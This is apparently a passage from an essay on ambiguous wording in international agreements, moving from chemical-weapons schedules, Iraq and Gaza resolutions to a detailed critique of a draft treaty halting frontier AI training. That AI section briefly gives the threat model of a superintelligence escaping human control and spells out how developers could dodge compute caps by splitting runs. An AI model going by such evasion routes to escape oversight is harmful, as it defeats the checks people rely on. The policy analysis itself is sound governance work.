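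The gap in the schedules made secret work on novichok easier to hide. A member has to declare even small-scale production of a listed nerve agent for research and admit inspectors, but members had no such routine duties for novichok. In November 2019 they agreed by consensus, with Russia's support, to add several families of chemicals to the schedules, which closed most of the gap. They used a simplified procedure that needs no ratification, and the change took effect in June 2020.

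Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, responded that poisoning a person with a nerve agent counts as using a chemical weapon. Once again, the general definition covered a new chemical that the exact list had missed. This supports Canfil's theory about wording, but it undermines the contrast between the two treaties, because the Convention contains both an exact list and a general definition.

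The Convention has been less successful where it is vague. Its permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control", but it does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Governments then argued for years about whether police could lawfully use such chemicals. In December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10, with Russia opposed and 33 members abstaining, to adopt an understanding that spraying them into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement under the treaty.

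## When open wording leads to deadlock

Droughts, epidemics and new weapons put several open clauses under strain, but the parties mostly kept those agreements going. Under Resolution 242 and the Good Friday Agreement, parties went for years without carrying out part of a text they had accepted. Critics of constructive ambiguity blame the wording for such deadlocks:

- The parties stopped cooperating over the very point that the drafters had left open.
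- Each side defended its refusal by quoting the text.
- Exact wording would have removed that defense, and at least one side would then have acted differently.

Defenders think the wording only recorded a disagreement that would have existed anyway:

- The parties disagreed about the point before anyone drafted the text.
- None of them would have accepted wording that settled the point against it.
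- Interests and relative strength, rather than words, decided what each side did afterward.

Most of these premises are compatible. The arguments conflict over whether exact wording would have changed anyone's conduct. Israel also defied later Security Council resolutions on settlements, which were clear, and this is some evidence for the defenders. States do tend to obey precise rules, such as those on diplomatic immunity. But Papić doubts that precision is the only reason, because every government has diplomats abroad who need the same protection.

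### The same text with different results

A better test is to compare outcomes under the same text. Resolution 242 has one withdrawal clause for all the territory Israel captured in 1967. Israel left Sinai in 1982 and still holds the West Bank, so the clause alone can't explain either result. Sinai had an old international border and few inhabitants, and Egypt could offer peace in return for it.

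Egypt and Israel replaced the open clause with an exact one in their 1979 treaty, but they had already agreed in principle on a full withdrawal at Camp David the year before. The exact wording helped them carry out a decision they had made for other reasons.

In Northern Ireland, the parties never amended the 1998 section on weapons. Disputes over it kept bringing down the executive until the IRA disarmed in 2005, after which the order of steps no longer mattered. The executive still collapsed in 2017 over a heating-subsidy scandal and in 2022 over trade rules after Brexit. The open wording gave the parties something to fight about, but their fights were so damaging because the power-sharing rules let either main party bring down the government.

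These comparisons show that open wording is not enough to produce a deadlock, though it may still contribute to one. It seems to prolong disagreements more often than it creates them, because it gives each side a respectable reason to refuse. It also tempts leaders to promise their followers different things. Blair would have had no reason to write his letter to Trimble if the agreement had required disarmament first.

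### The missing alternatives and the forgotten cases

How much a deadlock counts against open wording depends on what else the negotiators could have agreed on. If they could have agreed on an exact text, the whole deadlock counts against the open wording. If the only alternative was no text, the deadlock counts only to the extent that it left people worse off than no agreement would have. Open wording did well by the second standard in Northern Ireland, because nine years of intermittent government were much better than a return to war. Resolution 242 is harder to judge. It gave later negotiators a common starting point, but the envoy appointed under it achieved little, and nobody knows whether Egypt and Israel would have made peace without the resolution.

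The well-known cases also exaggerate how often open wording goes wrong, because people rarely study a vague clause that caused no trouble. Looking only at deadlocks can also make a feature they share seem more important than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 open clauses end in deadlock, and that all 20 lack an authoritative interpreter, as do 900 of the other 980. The risk without an interpreter is then 20 in 920, or 2.2 percent, barely above the overall rate of 2 percent.

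Ambiguous drafts that failed to win consent are also easy to overlook. In 1974 Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican diplomat who had proposed Article VI's duty to negotiate, wanted to settle a dispute over compensation for expropriated foreign property. Byers quotes him suggesting a formula abstract enough to cover both sides' positions without changing either. That December the General Assembly adopted a charter that addressed such compensation, but the United States, Britain and four other Western states voted against it.

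### Five conditions

The three main cases suggest five conditions that make deadlock more likely:

- A forcing event makes a party act on one reading. Until then, governments can disagree about a text at little cost.
- The act is hard to divide or reverse. Parties can split a sum of money, but they can't hold half an election.
- No authoritative interpreter exists, so neither side can lose the argument.
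- One side gains from delay and has no reason to settle.
- Leaders have promised incompatible readings, in public or in private, so a compromise would expose at least one of them.

| Condition | Resolution 242 | NPT Article VI | Good Friday Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing event | Weak: no deadline, though Jarring's 1971 questions exposed the gap | None since 1995 | Yes: forming the executive |
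| Hard to divide or reverse | Partly: land can go back in stages, but settlements are hard to remove | No: states can cut arsenals gradually and rebuild them | Partly: weapons can go in batches, but a party is either in office or out |
| No authoritative interpreter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One side gains from delay | Yes: Israel | Yes: the nuclear-weapon states | Unclear |
| Incompatible promises | Yes | Weak | Yes |
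| Result | Deadlock outside Sinai | Slow erosion, lately close to deadlock | Repeated deadlock until 2007 |

The conditions came from these cases, so the cases can't confirm them. The cases that fit badly are more useful because they show where the list of conditions needs correcting.

Resolution 242 led to deadlock even though there was no deadline. Israel already held the land, so it acted on its own reading by staying. Open wording can therefore lead to deadlock without a forcing event if the existing situation matches what one side thinks the text allows. The same is true of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons if nothing changes.

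In Northern Ireland, it is hard to say which side gained from delay. The IRA kept its weapons while its prisoners went free, but Sinn Féin and the UUP both lost ministries whenever the executive fell. The DUP, which had opposed the agreement, gained most clearly because it took voters from the UUP. Negotiators should therefore also ask which of their rivals at home would benefit from a long dispute.

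Whether an issue can be divided depends partly on what an act means to people. The IRA could have destroyed its weapons a few at a time, and later it did. But in 1998, giving up even one rifle would have conceded that republicans owed disarmament in return for office.

The table's entry for an interpreter is the same in every case, so it can't explain why the results differed. Taba suggests that an interpreter helps, since Egypt and Israel accepted the tribunal's line within months. But Israel and Jordan settled their 1999 water dispute without one in less than six weeks. The drought forced them to act, but they were also free to agree on any amount of water, and Jordan could not wait.

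### Resolution 1441 on Iraq

On November 8, 2002, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including Syria, voted for Resolution 1441, which warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Their agreement broke down less than five months later, when the United States and Britain invaded.

According to Byers, each government had its own reason to accept an unclear text. Britain needed a legal case to show skeptical voters, and the United States needed Britain's support. France and Russia wanted to delay a war and perhaps avoid it. They also feared that without the text, the United States would invade Iraq and claim a right of self-defense against threats that were still developing. Such a war could have weakened the rules on the use of force everywhere and, with them, the Security Council, where both countries had a veto.

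The American and British case for war began with older resolutions. In 1990 the Council had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In 1991 it set the terms of a ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up weapons of mass destruction. Britain argued that the ceasefire had suspended the permission to use force without ending it, so a serious violation would revive that permission. In Resolution 1441 the Council found such a violation and offered Iraq one last chance to comply. On this reading, if Iraq failed to comply, the Council had to meet and discuss the failure, but no state had to wait for a second vote.

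Opponents held that the permission had ended in 1991. The ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, so individual states could not cancel it. The Council had attached no legal consequence to the violation it found. After the vote, every member, including the United States and Britain, confirmed that the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning a new violation would not by itself permit war.

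Byers traces part of this dispute to the governments' disagreement about how to read a resolution. Michael Wood, then the British foreign office's legal adviser, advised reading it in light of what the Council was trying to achieve. This makes it natural to assume that the Council wanted its demands enforced. The German jurist Jochen Frowein argued for a stricter reading, because the targeted state never consented to the resolution. On his view, only a clear authorization can justify an attack. Byers prefers the stricter approach but accepts that the law had not settled the question.

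Council members soon had to act on their readings. Iraq had to declare its weapons programs before the inspectors had finished their first month. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction*, written soon after the vote, predicted trouble if Iraq simply repeated that it had no banned weapons, because Washington and London would call that grounds for war and other Council members would probably object. Iraq made that declaration on December 7. The same day, the U.S. Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) advised that falsehoods or omissions would "by themselves" be a further material breach. This reading was contestable, because the Council had put "and" between false statements and failure to cooperate, which could mean that a breach required both.

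In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution. France announced that it would veto such a resolution, and the sponsors abandoned their proposal on March 17. The invasion of Iraq began three days later.

All five conditions were present. The troops waiting in the Gulf were a forcing event, because they could not stay indefinitely. An invasion could not be partial or reversed. No court had jurisdiction, and delay suited Iraq and the opponents of war. The promises were also incompatible. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text had no "hidden triggers" but did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. France, Russia and China declared jointly that it excluded any automatic use of force.

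Yet the result was war rather than deadlock, because the United States could invade without French cooperation. In Northern Ireland, neither side could form a government without the other. When a dispute over an open term can no longer be put off, parties that need each other's cooperation get stuck, but a party that can act alone may do so.

The wording probably did not cause the war. President George W. Bush was determined to remove Saddam Hussein, and Byers concludes that the real choice was between an ambiguous resolution and none. But the wording may well have mattered to British participation. Polls indicated that British voters cared greatly about legality, and a text that plainly required a second vote would have left Blair without his main legal argument. Byers calls intentional ambiguity a "legal safety valve" that gains time. Here it gained about four months, during which inspectors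 returned to Iraq. The Council worded its next major resolution on Iraq, in May 2003, more tightly, ruling out any claim that it had retroactively approved the war.

### Resolution 2803 on Gaza

The war in Gaza began with the attack on Israel by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed the territory, in October 2023. A ceasefire took effect on October 10, 2025, under a 20-point plan from Donald Trump. On November 17 the Council endorsed the plan in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). The resolution and the plan, which the Council annexed to it, link three matters in open terms:

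- Withdrawal. As an International Stabilization Force "establishes control and stability", Israel's army will withdraw on the basis of "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization". It may keep a "security perimeter presence" until Gaza is "properly secure from any resurgent terror threat".
- Demilitarization. The force is to ensure the "permanent decommissioning of weapons from non-state armed groups". The plan describes this as putting weapons "permanently beyond use through an agreed process of decommissioning".
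- Statehood. After the Palestinian Authority completes its reforms and rebuilding makes progress, conditions "may finally be in place" for a "credible pathway" toward self-determination and a Palestinian state.

"Linked to" doesn't specify the order of steps, and "properly secure" is vague. The milestones are deferred, since Israel, the force, the United States and the plan's guarantors still have to agree on them. The schedule for Israel's withdrawal therefore needs Israel's consent, while Hamas has no say in it. The language on weapons resembles Northern Ireland's, and Tony Blair is a member of the Board of Peace, the body chaired by Trump that oversees the plan.

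The Council's members knew how much the text left open. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025) records thirteen votes in favor and abstentions by China and Russia. China called the text "vague and unclear" on the Board and the force. Algeria voted for it, saying the force would allow a "complete withdrawal" of Israeli troops. The American delegate acknowledged complaints about clarity but warned that a vote against was "a vote to return to war". As in 1967, the warring sides had no vote. The Council wrote that the parties had accepted the plan, but Hamas had not agreed to disarm and rejected the resolution.

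The plan's exact terms worked much better than its open ones. Hamas had to return all hostages within 72 hours, and Israel then had to free 250 prisoners serving life sentences and 1,700 detainees from Gaza. Both sides carried out the exchange, although the return of the dead took months. Both sides wanted the exchange, which is probably why they could agree on its terms in detail, so precise wording may not be the only reason it succeeded.

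The open terms produced a deadlock. Hamas kept its weapons and accused Israel of breaking the ceasefire with strikes and limits on aid. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the first phase allowed Israel to hold about half of Gaza, but by late April Israel's own maps showed it holding 64 percent. Local health authorities counted more than 1,000 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire. Ynet reported that in May the Board asked the Council to declare disarmament a condition for Israeli withdrawal, which would have given an open term an authoritative reading. But the Council's members were divided, with the United States blaming Hamas and most of the others blaming Israel as well.

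The Board then tried a new agreement. On July 30, 2026, it announced that Hamas had accepted a 15-point roadmap, which the Center for Israel Education (2026) has published with the Board's official explanation. Under the roadmap, Hamas and other groups would give up heavy weapons in phases, "linked to an Israeli withdrawal, in phases". This process would start only after both sides had kept their ceasefire promises, a committee of Palestinian administrators had entered Gaza, and the international force had deployed. A verification committee would certify each phase before the next began.

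This was much more exact than the resolution, but people immediately read it in different ways. Hamas officials said Israel had to start withdrawing first. Israeli sources wanted complete demilitarization before any withdrawal, according to JNS's *Board of Peace, Mladenov hail ‘historic’ agreement on Hamas disarmament*. The Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, said that withdrawal "must move in lockstep with decommissioning", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump announces deal for Hamas to disarm* (2026). His reading fits the text best. Yet in November the Board insisted that the agreement explicitly put full disarmament before withdrawal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*. The roadmap contains no such statement, and the Board's own explanation describes the process as "step-for-step".

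The roadmap also put off the hardest part, the timetable, which was due within 14 days after "all parties" approved the document. Netanyahu did not comment at first, and unnamed Israeli officials rejected the document, partly because the weapons would be stored in Gaza. Chatham House's *By agreeing to disarm, Hamas is trying to call Israel’s bluff* (2026) argued that delay suited both sides. Netanyahu faced an election in October and would lose voters by promising to withdraw, while Hamas could improve its standing by agreeing to disarm without having to do it soon.

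On November 17 the Board told the Council that the gap between "what has been agreed and what is happening on the ground" was the main risk to the process (Lee and Amiri 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*). Under American pressure, Israel approved a pilot deployment of the force at the end of the month. The force's commander expected to send up to 500 people within 60 days to an area under Israeli control (Cornwell 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). Israel's foreign ministry said the force's only task would be to disarm Hamas, but its tasks in the roadmap are to separate the two sides, monitor the ceasefire, train police and protect aid. By early December Israel held roughly 60 percent of Gaza (Slayton 2026, *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says*).

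Gaza meets the same conditions as Resolution 242. No deadline forced either side to act, and both gained from delay because Israel held territory and Hamas held weapons. Each told its supporters that the other had to move first. The ceasefire halted major fighting, so even this deadlock may be better than no agreement. However, AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reports that Mladenov warned the Council there would be no plan to return to if the ceasefire collapsed.

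Resolutions 1441 and 2803 are also famous failures, so they can show only that the conditions occur in cases that failed. The evidence from less famous texts is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Resolution 2249, on the Islamic State, left the legal basis for force open, but each government could act on its own legal theory whether or not the others accepted it.

### Ways of settling an open term later

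Parties that have left a point open can settle it later by making a new agreement, which is the only method that can change their obligations to one another. Egypt and Israel did this for Sinai, and the World Trade Organization's members did it for compulsory licenses. But a new agreement needs the consent that was missing the first time. It works when the parties' interests have changed, as Egypt's and Israel's had by 1979. If their interests have not changed, they are likely to write another text that leaves the point open, as happened with the Gaza roadmap.

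A neutral commission needs less agreement, because it only has to establish facts, as de Chastelain's did with the IRA's weapons. It is therefore most useful once the parties have agreed on which facts matter, and they also have to let it work and let it report enough to convince doubters. The verification committee for Gaza formally has a wider task, since it can hold back the next phase until both sides have kept their promises, but it can't make Israel or Hamas begin the first phase.

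Arbitrators can decide what a treaty's wording means as well as what happened, and the losing government can tell its voters that the arbitrators decided. But governments seldom submit vital interests to arbitration. Israel resisted it for years even over a few hundred meters of beach at Taba, and Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after the Marshall Islands sued it there over nuclear disarmament. Parties are more likely to agree to arbitration when they sign a treaty, before they know which disputes will arise or who would win them, than after a dispute has begun.

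Parallel steps let the parties avoid deciding who was right about the order. Suppose an armed group values its weapons at 100 and would give them all up for a withdrawal worth 150. If the group disarms first and the other side doesn't withdraw, the group loses 100. If both sides proceed in ten equal steps, with inspectors checking each, the group risks only 10 at a time, and either side can stop if the other cheats.

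In practice, the steps are rarely equal. A group that has given up nine-tenths of its rifles may still control the streets with the rest, so the last of ten steps can matter more than the first nine combined. Someone also has to take the first step, as Chatham House observes of Gaza. In Northern Ireland the IRA did so in July 2005 and Britain responded within days, but by then the IRA had less use for its weapons and Britain for its soldiers. Neither Israel nor Hamas had reached that point by December 2026.

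## AI halt terms that apply from the first day: limits, inspection and order of steps

An AI halt is an international agreement to stop training more capable AI systems, and possibly related research, for a time. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaigners have published several drafts. Governments would have to decide who moves first, as in Gaza, but also how much each must give up and who may check compliance.

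In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all thinking tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and nobody yet knows how to make it do what people want. If it pursued other goals, it might escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. They argue that countries have to stop together, because one that stops alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. They accept that a halt would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new surveillance powers.

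### What the parties would limit

An AI model contains a very large number of numerical values called parameters. In a training run, computers adjust these parameters until the model does well at some task. The first and usually largest run is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, write code or solve problems. Developers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Large runs need thousands of specialized AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could track them much more easily than software.

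Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, set four levels:

- Parties ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- They ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. All further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
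- Smaller runs need no approval.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the council does the monitoring.

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft allows. People could keep using existing models, but training another with that much compute would require a special exemption.

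The numbers have not changed since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated them in May, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) builds on the same draft. A conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July. In another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters describe the text as an illustration and admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Gaps in it are therefore more likely to be oversights than constructive ambiguity, but negotiators who copied the text would carry those gaps into a real treaty.

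Other drafts differ in whether they set a limit and in what happens above it. The main provision of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is a ban above a single limit. In *new ai safety treaty paper out*, crossing a limit leads to rigorous oversight, not a ban. Only some of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) specify a limit on compute. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China instead of a halt. A slowdown would need numbers at least as much as a halt would, since the two governments would have to agree on how slow development must be.

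### What a vague limit would do

Suppose the parties banned "substantial" training runs without giving a number. Every company with a large data center would soon have to decide whether its next run was legal. If its government allowed the run, the rival government could conclude that the halt had failed and allow a similar one. Neither government could undo the result, because a finished model is a file that people can copy. A vague limit would therefore meet at least two of the five conditions for deadlock from the first week.

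Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear treaty as a precedent for exact limits, but an exact limit also needs an exact way of measuring, which that treaty lacked at first. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better measurements.

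The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more exact about how to measure AI training runs than about which runs to exempt. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, so a developer might choose whichever number format made a run look smaller. The draft therefore requires the developer to count the operations both in the format used and after conversion to a standard format, and to report the higher figure. The technical body may allow runs of any size for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe. "Safe" is vague, but either the United States or China can veto an exception, so a dispute about its meaning leaves the ban in place.

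### Three runs under one limit

A limit can be exact and still leave open whether it applies to each training run or to their total. Suppose a state takes a model that existed before the agreement and trains it further in three runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. Each run is below the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, but together they come to 1.8 × 10^23, nearly twice the limit.

Article IV of the draft applies the limit to "any post-training run", and no clause counts successive runs together, so the state has complied with the plain wording. A rival could answer that a training run means "any computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters, which might include three sessions with one plan. It could add that Scher and colleagues want to prevent large modifications of existing models, however many runs they take. These arguments are reasonable, but the state could fairly reply that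 Article V expressly forbids splitting up groups of chips to avoid the rules, and that the draft has no similar ban on splitting up runs.

All three runs exceed 10^22 FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each one in writing. The rival would therefore at least know about the runs, and either side's inspectors can refuse the second or third. This closes most of the gap in practice. However, the state could then complain that an inspector had blocked a run below the limit, and the two governments would again be arguing about what the limit means.

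Developers can avoid even this check with smaller runs. Twenty runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP also total 1.8 × 10^23, and none of them needs a report. Sixteen H100s, the most that may stay outside a monitored facility, could finish all twenty runs in a little over four months, since by Scher and colleagues' figures they can do 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. The drafters restrict research into training methods designed to evade the limits, but dividing a run into parts requires no new method.

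Negotiators could fix this with a sentence saying that all training of a model since the agreement took effect, including training of any earlier model from which it was made, counts toward one total. They would also have to require developers to record which earlier models each model was made from. This is hard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, because a company might not know how much training others had already done. Routine updates would eventually use up a lifetime limit, so the parties might prefer to count training over a fixed period, such as a year.

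If the agreement banned "substantial" further training, the state could point out that its three runs add only 4.5 percent to the training of a model like DeepSeek-R1. The rival could reply that the test should be how much the model improved. A small amount of the right training can make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

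Both governments would have a reasonable case, and counting operations could not settle the dispute. Under the exact limit, they would agree on the size of each run and disagree only about whether to add the runs together, which they could settle before signing.

### Whose training counts

Private companies do most of the largest training runs, so a halt has to cover them. Article IV covers them in plain terms. Each party promises not to conduct runs above the limits and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them.

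Governments have chosen more open wording for companies before. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and some other governments wanted to limit it to public bodies, while the European Union wanted it to cover companies too. The final text requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's rules to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

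This gives governments a wide choice, but each party has to declare which option it will take, so the others know what to expect. It may change its declaration at any time. The arrangement is also fairly safe for a human rights treaty. If one country regulates its companies loosely, people there have less protection, but other countries can still protect their own citizens.

A halt could not work like that, because if one country chose "appropriate measures" that let a single company continue, the others would have given up their own progress without preventing the danger they feared. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defense and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. A similar exemption in a halt would let a government move a banned run to a military data center.

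### Who may inspect, where and how soon

Inspectors would have to work quickly, because large groups of chips can cross the limit very fast. Scher and colleagues calculated how long different numbers of H100s, or equivalent chips, would need to do 10^24 FLOP:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Less than 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 12 days |
| 100 | About 117 days |
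| 16 | About 2 years |

The parties accept continuous inspection at declared sites. The draft lists possible methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared work, and lets the technical body choose among them. Deferring this choice is sensible because the methods are still developing. In the meantime, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot confirm that the chips are doing only permitted work. A state that disputed the cameras for months would therefore be unable to use its chips during that time.

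The draft allows short-notice "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites where a party suspects cheating. Once the Executive Council approves one, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each party can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

The 24-hour deadline is exact but generous. By the figures in the table, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish eight banned runs in that time, although intelligence agencies would probably have noticed a site that large. A site with 10,000 chips could nearly finish one run. Searching vehicles would not stop anyone from sending the finished model out over a cable. Still, a vague deadline would be worse. In Article V, on gathering chips into monitored facilities, the parties promise inspectors only "timely access", which one government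 could take to mean an hour and another a week.

The choice of inspectors is another weak point, because both the country requesting the inspection and the host must approve the team. The technical body is supposed to help the parties keep lists of approved inspectors, and agreeing on those lists in advance would prevent most delays. Without agreed lists, the host could reject one name after another, much as three governments blocked the commissions under the 1947 peace treaties by appointing nobody.

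Scher and colleagues also allow "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive facilities. Neither government would open its intelligence agencies' computers without some such protection. But unless the parties listed the sensitive sites, or at least agreed on a minimum level of access, each could label as sensitive whatever it most wanted to hide.

### Who stops first

None of the draft's fifteen articles specifies how the agreement takes effect. Once it does, the limits on training apply immediately, but parties have 120 days to register their chips and move them into monitored facilities. For up to four months, each government would have to obey the limits without being able to fully check that the other was doing the same.

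The United States and China each have a reason to want the other to go first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American officials would therefore want inspectors in China before they stopped anything. Chinese officials might not want to reveal the location of every large data center before they saw American companies stop, because that information would also be useful to an attacker.

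Negotiators could avoid this dispute by writing that the halt would begin "in the context of effective verification". Both governments could accept those words and then wait, as the parties in Northern Ireland did over giving up weapons and forming a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the technical methods it reviewed needed years of development. A government that wanted to keep training would therefore interpret "effective verification" to mean the methods that were years away, rather than the inspections that could begin within a month.

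The draft's appendices contain a better solution. They set out a schedule that starts with the largest sites:

| Time after the agreement takes effect | Groups of chips under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the first step would cover most of the world's capacity. Inspectors and officials would arrive at these sites on the day the limits took effect, so neither government would have to halt for long without being able to check on the other. The appendices also describe stages before any ban, in which the two countries tell each other about large training runs and test inspection methods. Each government would then know roughly how well inspection worked before it had to rely on it.

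However, the schedule does not match the main text. Article V requires the parties to locate and register every group of more than 16 chips within 120 days, but in the appendix the drafters expect the smallest of these groups to take two years. A government that followed the appendix would breach Article V on day 121, and a rival looking for a reason to leave could cite the breach. Negotiators could easily correct the mismatch by moving the schedule into the agreement.

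A training run that is half finished on the first day would cause a more immediate dispute. Suppose a company has used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a new model when the agreement takes effect. It has to stop that run, which is over the limit. But it could save the unfinished model and argue that this is a model "created before" the agreement, which it may train further in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. The draft does not define when a model counts as created. The governments could avoid the problem by listing all large runs in progress and agreeing on what happens to each.

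### When the United States and China disagree

Under the draft, the Executive Council interprets the treaty. A party that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation, which is due within five days, and can then take the matter to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

This could work well for disputes that involve other countries, as long as the United States and China agree. It can't work for a serious dispute between those two, because the Council decides by consensus and no clause stops a member from voting on its own case. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but in such a dispute half of its initial members would be judging their own conduct.

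What matters then is what happens if the Council makes no decision:

| Question | Result if the two governments disagree |
|---|---|
| May a run above 10^22 FLOP start? | It does not start |
| May one party sell chipmaking equipment to another? | It does not sell |
| May inspectors visit a suspected site? | They do not go |
| Did a party break the agreement? | The Council makes no finding |
| Must a party switch off chips that nobody can verify? | Either government can veto the order |
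| May an emergency limit last more than 30 days? | The old limit returns |

Disagreement keeps the halt in place when a state asks for permission, as the drafters want, but it also protects a state that has been accused. The veto also weakens the rule about switching off chips, which would otherwise put pressure on the party that should face it.

The drafters write that the decision rules reflect geopolitical realities, and it is hard to imagine either government letting others outvote it on a matter of national security. But both have already accepted something close to this for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, to which both belong, a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. As Scher notes, no member has ever used this procedure, so nobody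 knows whether a great power would respect it. Still, the convention shows that governments can agree to a rule under which an inspection goes ahead if the council says nothing or cannot agree.

An AI halt could use the same rule, with inspections going ahead unless both governments objected. The parties could also send narrow questions of fact to a panel of engineers chosen in advance. One such question is whether three training runs totaled more than 10^23 FLOP, which is more like asking where a boundary pillar stood at Taba than asking what "withdrawal" means.

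Without such rules, a deadlock might soon escalate. Article XII of the draft allows a party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence to take protective action. The party should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may eventually use cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers. It judges the evidence itself, and the Council reviews the action afterward, again by consensus, so one side could act without the other, as with Iraq. Two nuclear powers would have strong reasons for restraint, but the treaty should specify how to count so that they don't have to rely on those reasons.

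### How exact limits age

The best argument against exact limits is that they grow weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, and after a little more than four years, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

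Other evidence suggests that the rate varies widely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training data from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small experiments of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Negotiators who consider only new algorithms would therefore miss the larger source of improvement in these experiments.

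Progress at the largest companies may have sped up recently. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research nonprofit METR, that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

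A limit on compute would not necessarily become outdated seven times as fast now. Loss falls both when methods improve and when companies use more compute, and a halt would prevent the latter. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years and then caught up all at once, with larger runs and a backlog of research. If that is right, part of the jump would not have happened under a halt. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that progress will be smooth.

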